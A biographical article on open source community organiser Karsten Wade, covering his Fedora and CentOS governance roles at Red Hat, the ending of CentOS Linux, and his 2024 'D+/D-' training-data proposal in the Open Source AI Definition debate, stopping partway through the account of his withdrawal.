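# Karsten Wade: his career in open source communities and his part in the Open Source AI Definition debate

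## Fedora, documentation and community work at Red Hat, 2001 to 2013

Karsten Wade, who uses the online name "quaid", is an organiser of open source software communities. He worked at the software company Red Hat from October 2001 to April 2023, mostly on how people join, run and sustain shared projects. In 2024, as an independent consultant, he took part in the public drafting of the Open Source AI Definition. He first proposed a compromise on training data, the material an AI model learns from, and then urged a stricter first version of the definition.

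### Open source, Red Hat and Fedora

Open source software has a licence that lets anyone use, study, modify and share it, which are known as the "four freedoms". Its source code, the text that programmers write and edit, is available to all. Without source code, studying or modifying a program is very hard. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), a US nonprofit, maintains the Open Source Definition (OSD) and approves licences against its criteria, which originated in the guidelines of Debian, a volunteer-built operating system. Much of what an AI model does comes from its training data, and people disagree about whether that data has to be open too.

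Red Hat makes its money from software that anyone may copy. Its best-known product, Red Hat Enterprise Linux, is an operating system for businesses, which pay a subscription for tested updates and support. Much of it is first developed in Fedora, a free operating system that Red Hat sponsors and that employees and volunteers build together. A chapter of *The Open Source Way 2.0* (2020), by Wade and two co-authors, describes Fedora as "upstream" of Red Hat Enterprise Linux, a programmers' term meaning that changes in Fedora flow into the paid product. People working downstream can also send their improvements back to Fedora.

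The company therefore depends on people it does not employ. Linux Today's *Fedora Goes to a Community-Dominated Board* reported the project's estimate that volunteers maintained about two-thirds of Fedora's packages, the separately installable pieces that make up the system. Red Hat could not give those volunteers orders, and Wade spent much of his career there working out what to do instead.

### Running the documentation

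The start date of October 2001 comes from Wade's own page on the Fedora wiki. The evidence is stronger from 2005, when mailing lists show him as a senior technical writer whose email signature pointed to Red Hat's guide to SELinux, a security system for Linux.

On 29 March 2005 Tammy Fox handed Wade the leadership of the Fedora Documentation Project, the group that wrote Fedora's manuals and release notes. Fox (2005), in *new project leader*, told the mailing list that he had "really stepped up". Fox also said that the leader would change at least once a year from then on, but Wade stayed for almost four years.

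Within ten days he had a steering committee of seven, four from outside Red Hat and three from inside. He chaired it and was responsible for everything from editing to web publication. Wade (2005), in *Fedora Docs Steering Committee*, wrote that a chair had to delegate or be overwhelmed, and that a little order made it easier to get things done. He added that a company can impose a process on its staff, but a process for a community "must arise from the community". He promised that the committee would do all its work in the open.

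Wade (2007) recorded in *FDSCo Meeting Minutes 10-Jan-2007* that he and Max Spevack, then leader of the Fedora Project, would work on a click-through contributor licence agreement. Such an agreement sets the terms on which a project may use contributions, and a click-through version lets new contributors accept those terms on a web page.

Elections to the committee followed in February 2007. Its members chose a chair each year to lead the project. In his call for candidates, *Nominations now open, Elections for FDSCo 2-Feb to 12-Feb*, Wade asked for "someone to replace me, either this time or next time", but nobody replaced him. Eight people stood for seven seats, and he came second with 18 votes to Paul Frields's 20 (Wade, 2007, *Election Results*).

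The next round of elections failed for lack of candidates. The committee suspended elections and adopted a looser arrangement, partly because it feared that a stale committee would discourage new leaders. On 20 January 2009, in *leadership (re)fresh*, Wade announced that it was "long past the time" for him to step back. He had led "first by succession, then by fiat, then by election". He argued that rotation gives more people a turn at being in charge and keeps the incumbent from burning out. He then asked the list's members whether they wanted to return to elections, which Fedora required of its official sub-projects, or become an informal interest group.

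Eight days later, Wade (2009) reported in *fresh leader* that he had seen "a reasonable consensus" in the replies to his public question and that the people who usually came to meetings had approved it. He then appointed Eric Christensen, without a ballot, to lead until the release of Fedora 11, with a general election to follow. This is a small example of how Wade worked when formal procedures had broken down.

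On the wiki, Wade describes himself as the "second and longest overdone" leader of the documentation. The handover from Fox and the messages of 2009 support the claim that he was second and show a long tenure, but there may have been a gap, since Spevack wrote in July 2007 that Wade had "previously" held the chairmanship. In *leadership (re)fresh*, Frields (2009), who by then led the entire Fedora Project, thanked Wade for years of effort and recalled that Wade had mentored him when he started.

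### An appointed seat on the Fedora Board

Greg DeKoenigsberg of Red Hat described Fedora's three layers of governance in *Interview with Greg Dekoenigsberg, Red Hat Community Architect*, posted by tbm. Anyone could start a special interest group with a wiki page, a mailing list and a chat channel. Steering committees, like the one for documentation, directed the larger sub-projects. The Fedora Board, under the Fedora Project Leader, sat above these committees.

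Wade joined the Fedora Board in July 2007. Spevack (2007), in *The "new" Fedora Board*, introduced him as one of five new members alongside four who stayed on, and gave his job as senior developer relations manager, a title Wade had used in his signature that February. He had moved from writing manuals to working with programmers outside Red Hat. The Fedora Project's official list of past members, *Membresía Histórica del Consejo y la Fedora Council*, shows him on the Board until December 2008. According to the same list, the Board had been advisory until July 2007, when it became the project's top governing body.

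The Board handled policy and direction and left engineering to the committees below it. In Linux Magazine's *Fedora Project Board Starts into 2010*, one member described its duty as "providing a vision for the future". The community elected some members and Red Hat appointed the others. Red Hat named one member before each election and waited until afterwards to name another, so that it could correct any imbalance in the result (Frields, 2008, *Red Hat Board Appointments*). It also extended Wade's term by one Fedora release, about six months, so that only half the Board would change at a time.

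The company thus chose him for his seat, without an election. By 2010 the Board had five elected and four appointed members, and the chair, who made the appointments on Red Hat's recommendation, also had a veto. Linux Magazine nevertheless found that the Board's history gave the impression that Red Hat recruited from within.

His other Fedora roles are harder to date. Wade lists himself as an ambassador, promoting Fedora mainly in the western United States, and as a "junior member" of the infrastructure team, which ran the project's servers. His own page is the only source for either role. His marketing work is better documented, since a Red Hat message from January 2008, *summary of internal RH changes that impact Fedora*, named him and Colby Hoke as leaders of the marketing effort.

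### What a community architect does

That message also set out Red Hat's plans for a Community Architecture team. Wade dates his membership of the "original" team from 2009, but *The Red Hat Community Architecture Team*, on Linux Today, describes Red Hat setting it up before the budget year that began on 1 March, around the time Frields took over Fedora in early 2008. Wade probably joined about a year later. His title varied. He signed himself "Community Gardener" in January 2009, the Linux Expo of Southern California billed him as "Sr. Community Gardener" in 2010, and his slides that May had "Sr. Community Architect".

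A community architect designs how an open source project is governed and how people join and contribute. For example, Gerold Kassube was Fedora's point person for LinuxTag, a German Linux conference, and kept that role after the reorganisation. Red Hat also made Spevack accountable inside the company for the result. According to *summary of internal RH changes that impact Fedora*, Spevack's best way to succeed was to work with Kassube and give him everything he needed. The architect's task was to find the money and support while Kassube continued to lead.

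Formal goals of this kind also helped the team justify a much larger budget. The Fedora Project's *Fedora Community Architect (FCA)* still describes the present-day version of the job as a bridge, with the holder arguing the community's case within Red Hat and explaining Red Hat's situation to the community. Wade's team also had duties beyond Fedora. The Fedora Project's *Community Architecture* page listed work with universities, including a summer programme for professors, and services to Red Hat's engineering, brand and sales departments.

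### *The Open Source Way*

One of those services, a handbook to teach colleagues at Red Hat how to work with communities, became Wade's best-known work. The team decided to write it in public. Tabini (2010) reported in *The Open Source Way* that Red Hat released the draft at the start of 2010 under a Creative Commons licence, which lets others reuse a text. Wade told Grams (2010), in *A handbook for the open source way, written the open source way*, that the team wrote in public so that outsiders would improve the book and the knowledge would survive if the team were lost.

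All Things Open, which runs a community education site, credits Wade as the original author. At the time, he described his role a little more modestly, calling himself lead author in *Handbook for practicing The Open Source Way* and sharing the credit in his slides with Red Hat's community team and Fedora contributors.

Each short section of *The Open Source Way* (Wade, 2010) gives a principle, a way to carry it out and a real example that shows why it matters. One rule tells organisers to use light, open tools such as wikis and mailing lists "and give out access". Another tells them to choose open tools that others can extend. Wade illustrated both with the handbook's own wiki, which ran on MediaWiki, the software behind Wikipedia. Contributors worked on the text there, and Wade periodically turned it into a book. Readers who spotted a gap could fill it without learning a publisher's tools,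 and the organisers could adapt the software to their needs.

He also believed in leaving work visibly unfinished. He left blanks for examples in the draft because he wanted examples from fields other than software, and he told Grams that any he wrote himself would all be about Fedora and Linux. This approach drew on the study of "communities of practice", groups whose members learn a craft from one another. Newcomers start at the edge of the group and become more expert if the group treats what they do there as real participation. Wade counted anyone who recommended the book to a friend as a participant already.

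A second edition, dated 16 December 2020, gives a rough indication of whether the blanks drew in contributors. Eight of its 13 chapter authors gave Red Hat email addresses, so the company still supplied most of the writers, though some came from outside. Wade wrote or co-wrote seven of the 18 chapters. The scope had narrowed. In 2010 Wade called people beyond technology "a top target audience", but the new edition is a guide to managing open source software communities.

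His introduction to *The Open Source Way 2.0* states its central opinion: "Focus on your end users and lower the barriers to participation all around." Wade reasoned that when someone writes software to solve a problem, people with the same problem start using it. A few become enthusiasts who promote it, and contributors come from users and enthusiasts alike. A project that neglects its users therefore loses potential contributors. Wade ranked caring about a project above skill because he thought skills were easier to teach. He also held that writing, event work and server maintenance deserve the same standing as code.

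Wade thought that someone who receives the keys to a project's systems should face a higher barrier than someone who submits a help article. In the chapter on governance, Dave Neary, Josh Berkus and Bryan Behrenshausen recommend a written "contributor ladder" with measurable steps for promotion. They consider 40 code reviews in three months a better test than a record of consistent help, because counting reviews also identifies valuable people who are not outspoken.

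### Volunteers with administrator rights

By 2013 Wade was applying the same thinking to servers. An open source project can publish open code while running its website, mailing lists and software builds on proprietary services. In an interview before his talk at SCALE 11x, that year's Southern California Linux Expo, he argued that a free software project should run entirely on free software, and Linux Today's *Interview* records his three reasons.

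The simplest reason is consistency, since a project gets the same assurances about its data, support and ownership of the code that it offers its own users. He was more interested in recruitment. Many system administrators would like to contribute but do not write code, and an open infrastructure team gives them a way to do so. They can work with new technology and "earn root via merit", which means gaining access to the account with full control of a machine. This applies the handbook's path for contributors to running servers. His later warning about the keys to systems sets a limit on this approach, because a careless or hostile administrator can do far more damage than a bad help page.

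Wade's remaining reason was that if volunteers know how the systems work and can supply parts of them, the project can keep running whoever its corporate sponsors are. The argument is weaker when it comes to money. Free software gives others the right and the means to rebuild a sponsor's servers, but somebody still has to pay for the machines. It was still a notable argument for a Red Hat employee to make, given how much Fedora relied on Red Hat.

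## CentOS, board seats and leaving Red Hat, 2013 to 2023

CentOS Linux was a free rebuild of Red Hat Enterprise Linux. Red Hat published the source code of its paid system, and the CentOS developers compiled it into an operating system that anyone could install without a subscription. They aimed to change only the branding and artwork. In a 2014 talk reported in *CentOS and Red Hat* (Edge, 2014), Wade said that CentOS might have more users than Fedora and Red Hat Enterprise Linux combined, though nobody knew for certain. He also thought that customers had probably used CentOS to negotiate lower prices for Red Hat's support.

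The demand went back to 2003, when Red Hat split its original product, Red Hat Linux, into Fedora, which was free but changed quickly, and a paid system that changed slowly. Neither suited people who wanted a free system that changed slowly, a problem Wade (2020), in *Balancing the needs around the CentOS platform*, called the "availability gap". He also described an "openness gap", meaning that outsiders could not easily contribute to the paid system because Red Hat developed it behind its firewall. CentOS filled only the availability gap, since a team that copies a finished system cannot accept changes to it.

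### What the 2014 agreement changed

By 2012 Red Hat was expanding into products that run on top of an operating system, such as cloud and storage software. The open source projects behind those products needed a stable base, but Fedora's frequent kernel updates kept breaking them.

That year Wade met Karanbir Singh, the leader of CentOS, at a conference. Wade already knew that Red Hat would either start its own free rebuild or join forces with CentOS, but he could not tell Singh. The two talked for several hours with Robyn Bergeron, who then led Fedora. Wade learned that Red Hat had dropped Xen, a system for running virtual machines, from version 6 of its product, and that CentOS had worked with Xen's developers to restore it for CentOS users. Red Hat wanted more projects to build on a stable core in this way.

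Red Hat and CentOS announced their agreement in January 2014. There was no company to buy, so Red Hat hired four of the core developers, and CentOS went from about one and a half full-time workers to five. Red Hat also invested in the project's infrastructure and became steward of its brand. Contributors could form special interest groups to make variants for storage, cloud computing and other uses. Red Hat kept the CentOS staff separate from the team that made the paid product, so CentOS needed its own build system, and this one would be visible to outsiders.

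One of Edge's readers noticed that the CentOS website now said it aimed to be "functionally compatible" with Red Hat's system, instead of "100% binary compatible". Johnny Hughes, one of the four developers Red Hat hired, replied that only the wording had changed. Red Hat sometimes compiled its software against versions of other components that it never released, so an exact match had always been impossible. The same point came up again six years later in a much angrier discussion.

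Wade states on his CentOS wiki page, *Karsten (quaid) Wade*, that he helped design the plan and led the project behind the agreement. The jobs he received afterwards are consistent with his account.

### Director, manager, secretary and liaison

CentOS had no formal governance before the agreement. The announcement listed a new Governing Board of nine: five existing core members, one person nominated from the community and three nominated by Red Hat, including Wade. He later wrote that he had "earned" his seat through his work on the agreement. That may be true, but Red Hat nominated him, as it had chosen him for the Fedora Board. Red Hat also hired four developers who sat on the board, so seven of the nine directors were its employees or nominees.

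Wade was also the engineering manager for the CentOS team, according to the Collaboration Summit's *Karsten Wade* (2014). A first-person post on Red Hat's website, evidently his because its writer held the same combination of roles, describes the manager as "the buffer and champion internally" for Hughes, Singh, Jim Perrin and Fabian Arrotin, so he was managing four of his fellow directors.

According to CentOS's *Board minutes 2016-05-18* (2016), Wade was the first volunteer when the board considered having a secretary to take and post its minutes, with the job rotating after three meetings. The role lapsed at some point. In November 2019 Perrin told the board that people requested minutes more than anything else, and the directors promised to publish them within 48 hours of each meeting. They revived the post the next month, and Wade recorded in *Minutes for CentOS Board of Directors 2019-12-18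 Meeting* that he would hold it until about June 2020.

Wade was the Red Hat liaison from 2014, a role that carried far more power. Under CentOS's list of board responsibilities, Red Hat appoints the liaison from among the directors, and the liaison must be a Red Hat employee. The liaison explains Red Hat's business concerns to the board and takes the community's concerns to Red Hat.

The board normally decides by consensus. A proposal needs three votes in favour and no objections, and anyone who objects must give a reason. If the directors cannot agree on a matter that Red Hat considers urgent or critical to its business, CentOS's voting rules allow the liaison, in exceptional circumstances, to decide for them, and the board cannot overturn the decision. The liaison must wait three working days before deciding unless a majority of directors are present or have voted. On all other matters,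 the liaison has one ordinary vote.

Wade gave up the liaison role in June 2020. *Minutes for CentOS Board of Directors for 2020-06-10* (Wade, 2020) records that Brian Exelbierd became liaison and Thomas Oulevey replaced Wade as secretary. Until then the liaison could take part in discussions as an individual, but at Red Hat's request the board agreed that Exelbierd would always represent the company. Wade remained a director, so he had a vote but no special power when the board ended CentOS Linux that November.

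### Ending CentOS Linux

Red Hat announced CentOS Stream in September 2019. CentOS Linux was a copy of Red Hat's paid system, released after it. Stream instead comes just before the paid system, and developers release each update as soon as they have finished and checked it (CentOS, 2020). Outsiders can therefore propose changes before Red Hat ships them to customers. The drawback is that Stream users receive new code earlier than those customers do.

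Red Hat had wanted to end the rebuild even before CentOS 8 came out. CentOS's *2019 meeting minutes*, which the project published later, contain terse notes of the board's private talks. Perrin reported a marked decline in revenue connected with the paid system. Wade suggested asking for more time and raised the possibility of moving the rebuild to an umbrella body such as the Software Freedom Conservancy, a nonprofit that gives open source projects a legal home. He did not think this was ideal, but thought it might be "less distasteful than the immediate killing of the clone". He urged the board to be open about what Red Hat had asked for and what the directors had agreed to. The board then warned Red Hat by citing New Coke, the reformulated drink that set off a revolt among Coca-Cola's customers.

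Red Hat temporarily gave way at a meeting in September 2019, whose minutes CentOS (2019) published. It agreed to ship the rebuild as CentOS 8, but it did not want to discuss the system's lifespan in public and wanted the option of ending it with one year's notice. The board accepted the company's plan and committed to a "shift away from the rebuild". The CentOS website nevertheless promised maintenance updates for version 8 until 31 May 2029.

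In March 2020, Chris Wright, Red Hat's chief technology officer, told the board more bluntly that there would be no rebuild of version 9 and that Red Hat wanted the rebuild of version 8 to end too, according to the minutes from CentOS (2020). Hughes preferred to keep version 8 going and warned that Oracle could pick up the work and draw away the largest groups of users. Rich Bowen, the project's community manager, asked for early and clear communication. Mike McLean, another director, acknowledged that the board had talked in public only about Stream's benefits and had held back the rest "for PR reasons". Wade attended, but the minutes record no opinion from him.

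The vote came on 11 November 2020, after another presentation by Wright. Oulevey (2020), in *Minutes for CentOS Board of Directors for 2020-11-11*, listed four resolutions:

- CentOS Linux 8 would end in December 2021.
- CentOS Linux 9 would not start.
- CentOS Stream 8 would continue for the full-support phase of Red Hat's version 8.
- CentOS Stream 9 would start with the test release of Red Hat's version 9.

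Oulevey wrote that a majority approved them. Wade called the result a consensus decision, and Hughes told the CentOS mailing list that it was "reluctant" but unanimous. Hughes also explained that the directors negotiated because they knew that if they refused, the liaison could impose everything Red Hat wanted, with no real input from them. That power influenced the outcome even though nobody used it. In a later message to the list, Hughes wrote that the directors had got all the concessions they could.

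### Wade's defence and his critics

The public learned of the decision on 8 December. People who had just installed CentOS 8 had about a year to replace it, instead of the more than eight years they had expected.

Wade answered on the CentOS blog on 19 December. He acknowledged that people felt betrayed and said he had been part of the decision. His main reason was the openness gap. Red Hat had developed its paid system in private for almost twenty years, and Stream would start to move that work into the open. He admitted that the board knew the decision might reopen the availability gap, but he was confident that Stream could handle "95% (or so)" of what people did with CentOS Linux. He gave no data for this figure. He asked users to describe their needs to a Red Hat team working on alternatives, and to trust the company and the board.

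The post drew 83 comments. Many critics objected to Red Hat cutting short a system already in use, not to Stream itself. One commenter, whose team ran about 14,000 CentOS machines for researchers across the United States, feared that hardware makers would stop supporting a system that kept changing. Chris Mair, a freelance consultant, pointed out that Scientific Linux, another rebuild, had closed because the physics laboratories CERN and Fermilab had settled on CentOS 8. Mair thought Red Hat should cancel version 9 and honour the dates for version 8. Wade explained in the post why Red Hat wanted Stream, but not why version 8 had to end early.

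Other readers asked why the two systems could not coexist. Wade replied that they were "antithetical" and that the project would do both poorly. Japheth Cleaver proposed two separate projects, with a new name for Stream. When another reader suggested handing the CentOS brand to the community, Wade argued that people associated it too closely with Red Hat for the company to give it away. That may be a good reason for Red Hat to keep the name, but it does not explain why Stream had to use it.

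Wade had a better case on compatibility. He asked one critic how anyone knew that CentOS Linux was fully compatible with Red Hat's product, and Hughes had conceded in 2014 that the match was never exact. A user replied that in his experience packages made for one system ran on the other and the same bugs appeared in both. Stream had not yet met that practical standard.

Many commenters suspected that Red Hat wanted to sell more subscriptions. One defender thought this unlikely, because Red Hat could have done far more damage to the rebuilds by withholding source code that it had no duty to publish. The 2019 minutes give the suspicion some support, since the directors discussed falling revenue and companies that used CentOS as a threat when negotiating with Red Hat. Wade mentions neither in his post. Exelbierd, his successor as liaison, was more direct. One commenter quoted him from a January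 2021 Register article, which reported that CentOS Linux was ending because Red Hat refused to invest in it.

Wade replied most fully to the charge of secrecy, in an email of 21 December that was also titled *Balancing the needs around the CentOS platform* (2020). He argued that much of the project's direction had been public since 2014, including its open build systems and its plans for different versions of CentOS. He said that Red Hat's talks with the directors had covered confidential business plans, and that the board would have announced the result "one minute sooner" if it could have. He added that it was right to bring an unfinished plan to the community, because people's responses would help to complete it.

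This is hard to reconcile with the minutes from March, when a director said the board was holding back for the sake of publicity. Users could comment on how to replace CentOS Linux, but the board had already decided to end it. Wade had argued for openness in 2019, but the minutes don't show how hard he pressed the point.

### After Red Hat

Red Hat laid Wade off in April 2023, according to his Fedora page. The layoff did not automatically end his place on the CentOS board, because only the liaison had to be a Red Hat employee. He had left the board by August 2024, when he was not among the ten directors listed as present or absent in CentOS (2024).

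He went into consulting. The Software Freedom Conservancy's *Karsten (quaid) Wade*, a 2023 speaker biography, states that he formed the Open Community Architecture Group after his years at Red Hat. He intended it to be a lasting business bringing together consultants from different fields. The firm also appears as Open Community Architects. SCALE's *Karsten Wade* (2022), a conference page headed July 2022, lists him as its founder, which would mean he started it while still at Red Hat. But SCALE's page for a later conference has identical text, so the organisers may have updated the older page.

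The 2023 biography also mentions "Open Equity", a concept Wade first presented that year, but does not explain it. He expected research on it to begin soon and was inviting people to take part. All Things Open's profile, online by November 2024, emphasises his interest in the ethical and social effects of open source. No known public work of his dates from 2025 or 2026.

There is no sign that Wade ever sat on the board of the Open Source Initiative (OSI), whose AI definition he worked on in 2024. A spreadsheet headed *Python Software Foundation*, which also covers the OSI, lists the OSI's directors from 2008 to 2021 without him. He is also absent from the OSI's *OSI Board of Directors*, which shows the board after the 2022 election, from the 17 candidates in its *2022 OSI Board Election Results* (2022), and from the directors named in its *Announcing the new directors of OSI board* (2025).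 These records do not cover the years before 2008, but his biographies list his Fedora and CentOS seats and none at the OSI. In 2022 individual members voted on four of the OSI's ten seats, affiliated organisations voted on another four, and the board filled the other two. The votes were advisory, and the board made the formal appointments.

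## Testing the draft AI definition and proposing two labels, 2024

Programmers change a program by editing its source code, which they then compile into a binary, the file that a computer runs. The OSD therefore requires the source code in "the preferred form in which a programmer would modify the program". AI models do not fit this rule well. Much of the code their developers write is for training, in which a computer processes the training data and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Someone with only the code and the weights can run and tune the model but cannot rebuild it.

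In a reply to Wade's *Proposal to handle Data Openness in the Open Source AI definition* (2024), a member of the OSI's forum who posted as thesteve0 compared a model's weights to a binary, and its data and code together to source code. He wrote that if every binary of PostgreSQL, an open source database, disappeared, he could compile a new one immediately, but he could not recreate lost weights for Llama, Meta's language model, without the data and the code. Paris, Moon and Guo (2025) also concluded that code and weights are not enough to secure the four freedoms without documentation and training data.

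In the forum thread *The ZOOOM approach on Asset Openess*, a defender of the OSI's process denied that data is the "source" of an AI system, citing a policy brief that distinguishes compiling code from converting text into tokens and vectors. But the brief also recommends a path from training data to output that outsiders can verify, which is hard to provide without the data.

Many developers cannot publish their training data even when they may lawfully train on it. The Open Source Initiative's weekly forum digest, the *Open Source AI Definition* update of 9 September 2024, gives two examples. Japanese copyright law allows training on publicly available works, but sharing the resulting dataset requires the copyright holders' permission. EU law lets researchers copy protected material but restricts them from sharing the collection. A definition that required the data would exclude such developers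 even if they wanted to be open.

### How the OSI drafted its requirements

The OSI began its work on AI in 2022. Early in 2023 it proposed a process that would end in 2025, but the groups it consulted feared that EU regulators would write their own definition first. The board set a deadline of October 2024 and insisted that some existing AI systems had to qualify.

In February 2024, four groups of volunteers each studied one system and voted on which components a person needs in order to exercise the four freedoms. The votes put training datasets in the "maybe required" category. In its report on the process, the Open Source Initiative acknowledged that its line between "maybe required" and "likely required" was arbitrary. It wanted to see whether a definition that did not require the data would include models that were clearly not open source.

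The vote later caused a dispute because the group studying Llama 2 could vote minus one and the other groups could not. In the Open Source Initiative (OSI) thread *We heard you*, a participant called Sam, who was building an open source AI project, argued that this let one group cancel the others' votes. He counted 28 votes for requiring training datasets, while the OSI had counted 20. The OSI removed the negative votes and said that the results stayed the same. One volunteer who had voted thought the vote was evenly split, with no consensus for making the data optional. He considered the OSI's choice a political one that it was entitled to make.

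The ninth draft, version 0.0.9, followed on 22 August 2024, according to All Things Open's *OSI to host State of the Source Track on Tuesday, October 29* (2024). The draft required developers to release their code and weights on open terms but did not require the training data. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, was disappointed at first but thought the exemption was pragmatic. At the time, no model trained entirely on openly licensed data performed nearly as well as the best models with public weights.

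In place of the data, developers had to supply "data information", a description detailed enough for a skilled person to "recreate a substantially equivalent system using the same or similar data". It would cover the datasets used, where they came from, and how the developers had selected, labelled and cleaned them. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Open Source Artificial Intelligence Definition 1.0* (2025) records that version 1.0 kept the "substantially equivalent system" test.

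Nobody had defined "substantially equivalent". In the Open Source Initiative's *Open Source AI Definition* update of 23 September, one participant asked for a more precise term, and Sam noted that an identical copy was unrealistic because training involves randomness and depends on the hardware. Since two models trained on the same data will differ slightly, the test had to allow some difference, but the draft did not specify how much.

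Wade helped test the draft in a trial that took place mostly in May 2024. Volunteers checked 13 AI systems against it, and Wade and Victor Lu, both independent consultants, reviewed Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company xAI. Most reviewers could not finish because they could not find the documents they needed. The OSI concluded that Grok, Llama 2, Phi-2 and Mixtral lacked required components, while Pythia, OLMo, T5 and two models from the LLM360 project passed. The results supported the OSI's hypothesis that the definition could exclude Llama without requiring training data, but they did not show that anyone could rebuild the models that passed.

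### An experiment with OpenVLA

In late June 2024, Wade posted *An open call to test OpenVLA*, which took up another participant's idea for a controlled experiment. The experiment would test whether someone needs the full training dataset to recreate a model, or whether data information is enough.

Wade had come across OpenVLA, a model that controls robots, while researching a newsletter. He filled in the OSI's review spreadsheet for it and spot-checked about half a dozen sources in its training data, the Open X-Embodiment Dataset. All the sources he checked had a Creative Commons licence that allows reuse with credit. He concluded that OpenVLA met every requirement of the draft and also had an open dataset, and he asked others to check his work. The experiment required a model with open data because it had to compare a rebuild that used the data with one that did not.

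His plan had three steps:

1. Write a set of tests that reliably shows whether a model is the same as openvla-7b, the published version.
2. Recreate the model twice by identical methods, once with the original dataset and once with only the data information, using all the other available materials both times.
3. Run the tests on both new models and compare them with the original.

The rebuild from the full dataset would serve as a control, showing how much difference to expect from retraining alone, since retraining never gives quite the same weights. Only a larger gap in the other rebuild would count against data information. Wade called the plan a "straw-draft", a rough version for others to improve, and did not claim that it met scientific standards. The plan did not say where the second team would find "similar" data, which could be expensive to get for robots.

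When the discussion turned to what counts as the same model, he suggested the terms "functionally similar" or "practically similar". He also asked whether a rebuilt model's benchmark scores should have to be within a set range of the original's, and whether the test should cover the benefits people wanted from open data. Benchmark scores alone would not measure those benefits, because a rebuilt model could perform as well as the original even if researchers could not find out what the original had learned from.

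The OSI's director, who posted as stefano, replied that the organisation had started talking to students at Carnegie Mellon University who would try such an experiment. The OSI's *Open Source AI Definition* update of 1 July 2024 described similar work by master's students there. But the thread received only three replies, the last on 25 June, according to the OSI's forum index, and none reported a result. In September Wade was still hoping to find someone who could run the test. It is unclear whether the students ever ran it.

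### D+ and D-

Without an experiment to settle the matter, Wade proposed a compromise. He probably posted it between 9 and 15 September 2024, because the Open Source Initiative summarised it in its *Open Source AI Definition* update of 16 September but did not mention it in the update of 9 September.

Participants had been arguing over whether to require the training data. Wade thought the answer should depend on why a developer had withheld it. He proposed two labels: "D+" for open source AI systems released with their training data, and "D-" for systems whose developers could not release some or all of the data for reasons outside their control. D- developers would have to open everything else and show integrity in how they had obtained the data.

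He sorted developers into four quadrants, according to their rights over the data and their willingness to share.

| Quadrant | Developer's position | Label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| N | Has the rights to the data and releases it with everything else | D+ |
| P | Would release the data but lacks the rights, and opens everything else | D- |
| M | Has the rights to open the software and data but chooses not to | None |
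| O | Lacks the rights to the software or data, or chooses not to license them | None |

Quadrant M also included developers who withheld data for competitive reasons or could not prove where it came from. Wade compared such data to Schrödinger's cat, which in the thought experiment is neither alive nor dead until someone opens the box. As long as a dataset stays closed, outsiders cannot tell whether the developer has the right to release it. This was a serious difficulty because developers in M and P can publish exactly the same things and differ only in their reasons for withholding the data.

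His worked example was OpenVLA, the robot model from June. He put the Open X-Embodiment Dataset in quadrant N, because it had a proper licence, and OpenVLA in P as a candidate for D-. He argued that its makers had opened so much else that they would probably have released the data if they could. In June, however, he had written that OpenVLA's dataset was public and openly licensed, which would make the model D+. He linked to his June post without explaining the change, so the example does not convincingly show why anyone needed a D-.

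Medical data made a better case for including models whose training data can't be shared. A hospital might collect tissue images ethically and still have to protect them, and Wade did not want the definition to exclude a useful model trained on them. He also asked whether a D- system was like open source code that runs only on an IBM mainframe. The two differ because anyone can read all of the mainframe code, even if few can run it, while a D- model lacks part of what people need to study it.

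### Checking a developer's reasons

The first problem other participants raised was verification. One of them, kjetilk, pointed out that people who cannot see a dataset may be unable to check who holds the rights to it, and that somebody would have to do the checking. Wade admitted there was a "chicken-and-egg problem", since a developer who truly needs the exception probably cannot fully prove that need.

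Wade proposed self-certification for datasets, similar to the developer certificate of origin that contributors to open source projects often sign. That certificate is a short statement that they have the right to submit their code, and projects generally take their word for it. Under Wade's proposal, a developer would choose a licence with a data exception and complete its checklist. Developers who met every condition could use the D- label, but they would have to publish their answers. If anyone later proved an answer false or misleading, the model would immediately lose its licence, and its makers could no longer use any licence that complied with the OSAID.

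He accepted that some people would lie, but argued that if they had to write down their lies and make binding promises on them, they might find the risk of getting caught greater than the reward. He also hoped that courts would enforce the certificate through estoppel, a legal principle that can hold people to statements others have relied on. He did not specify what the checklist would contain or how anyone could verify its items. One supporter liked the clear rules on revocation and thought users could reasonably rely on a developer's certification. The supporter added that new laws on disclosing data sources might soon require much the same thing.

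A participant called Shamar warned that if a whistleblower revealed that a D+ system had not been trained on the published data, the legal status of every model built on it could suddenly change. Developers could also publish a clean dataset but train on another, hiding a bias or a backdoor in the weights. Wade's penalty would punish developers who lied, but honest users would also lose their licence to the model.

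Shamar also questioned integrity as a criterion. Someone had spent years planting a backdoor in XZ Utils, an open source compression tool, but this did not change the software's legal status, because open source licences had never depended on a developer's character.

Wade divided legitimate reasons into legal and ethical ones. Legal reasons included copyright and privacy law. Ethical reasons applied where the law gave no guidance, such as when publication could embarrass people or expose their identities. Because laws differ between countries, he considered offering the dataset only where it was legal. People elsewhere would get only the model, and anyone who evaded the restriction would bear the legal risk.

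The participant shujisado, who had long promoted the term "open source" in Japan, thought the legal category was sound and gave the EU's data protection law as the clearest example. He worried about the ethical category because its limits were unclear and a company could present a trade secret as an ethical concern. A checklist would not prevent this if the company decided for itself what was ethical.

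Thesteve0 objected to any exception. He argued that nobody would call a program open source if its authors kept two libraries secret, however well they documented them. He said that if the OSI wanted gradations, it should try them first on software, which its members understood, and that it could loosen the rules for AI later.

Wade replied that software already had a way to mix open and closed parts. An open source library can be used in a proprietary application without losing its licence, because programmers understand the boundary between them. The Lesser General Public License (LGPL) was written for this kind of combination. He said nobody yet understood the boundary between training data and a model, so AI might need something similar. Sam identified a flaw in this comparison when he discussed the LGPL later that month in *The Missing Third Leg*. A library under that licence is fully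 open source even if the program around it is not, whereas a D- system would carry the label even though part of the system itself was closed.

The best argument for the scheme came from a participant called zack. He would have preferred to reserve the OSAID name for systems with open data but doubted that the OSI would accept this. He argued that two labels would at least give developers a reason to improve. Users could criticise them for a D-, and they could take credit for a D+, a reward the existing draft did not offer. He shared the doubts about verification but thought the problem was no worse than with ordinary open source software.

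Shujisado came to support two tiers as well, though he had warned that "D-" sounded inferior. He thought it unfair that a developer who built on the open datasets of Japan's National Institute of Informatics would get the same label as one who disclosed only the minimum. Sam thanked Wade for offering a detailed solution but wanted D+ to be the default and, ideally, the only option.

### Why Wade withdrew it

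Wade posted his withdrawal on or before 8 October 2024, since it came before the final replies in the thread and the Open Source Initiative's forum index gives that date for the last message. He probably posted it no earlier than the end of September, when someone who appears to be Wade was still defending two labels in another thread. That writer asked what a developer should do if a model relied on satellite images that anyone could download but nobody could redistribute, and admitted to being "stumped".

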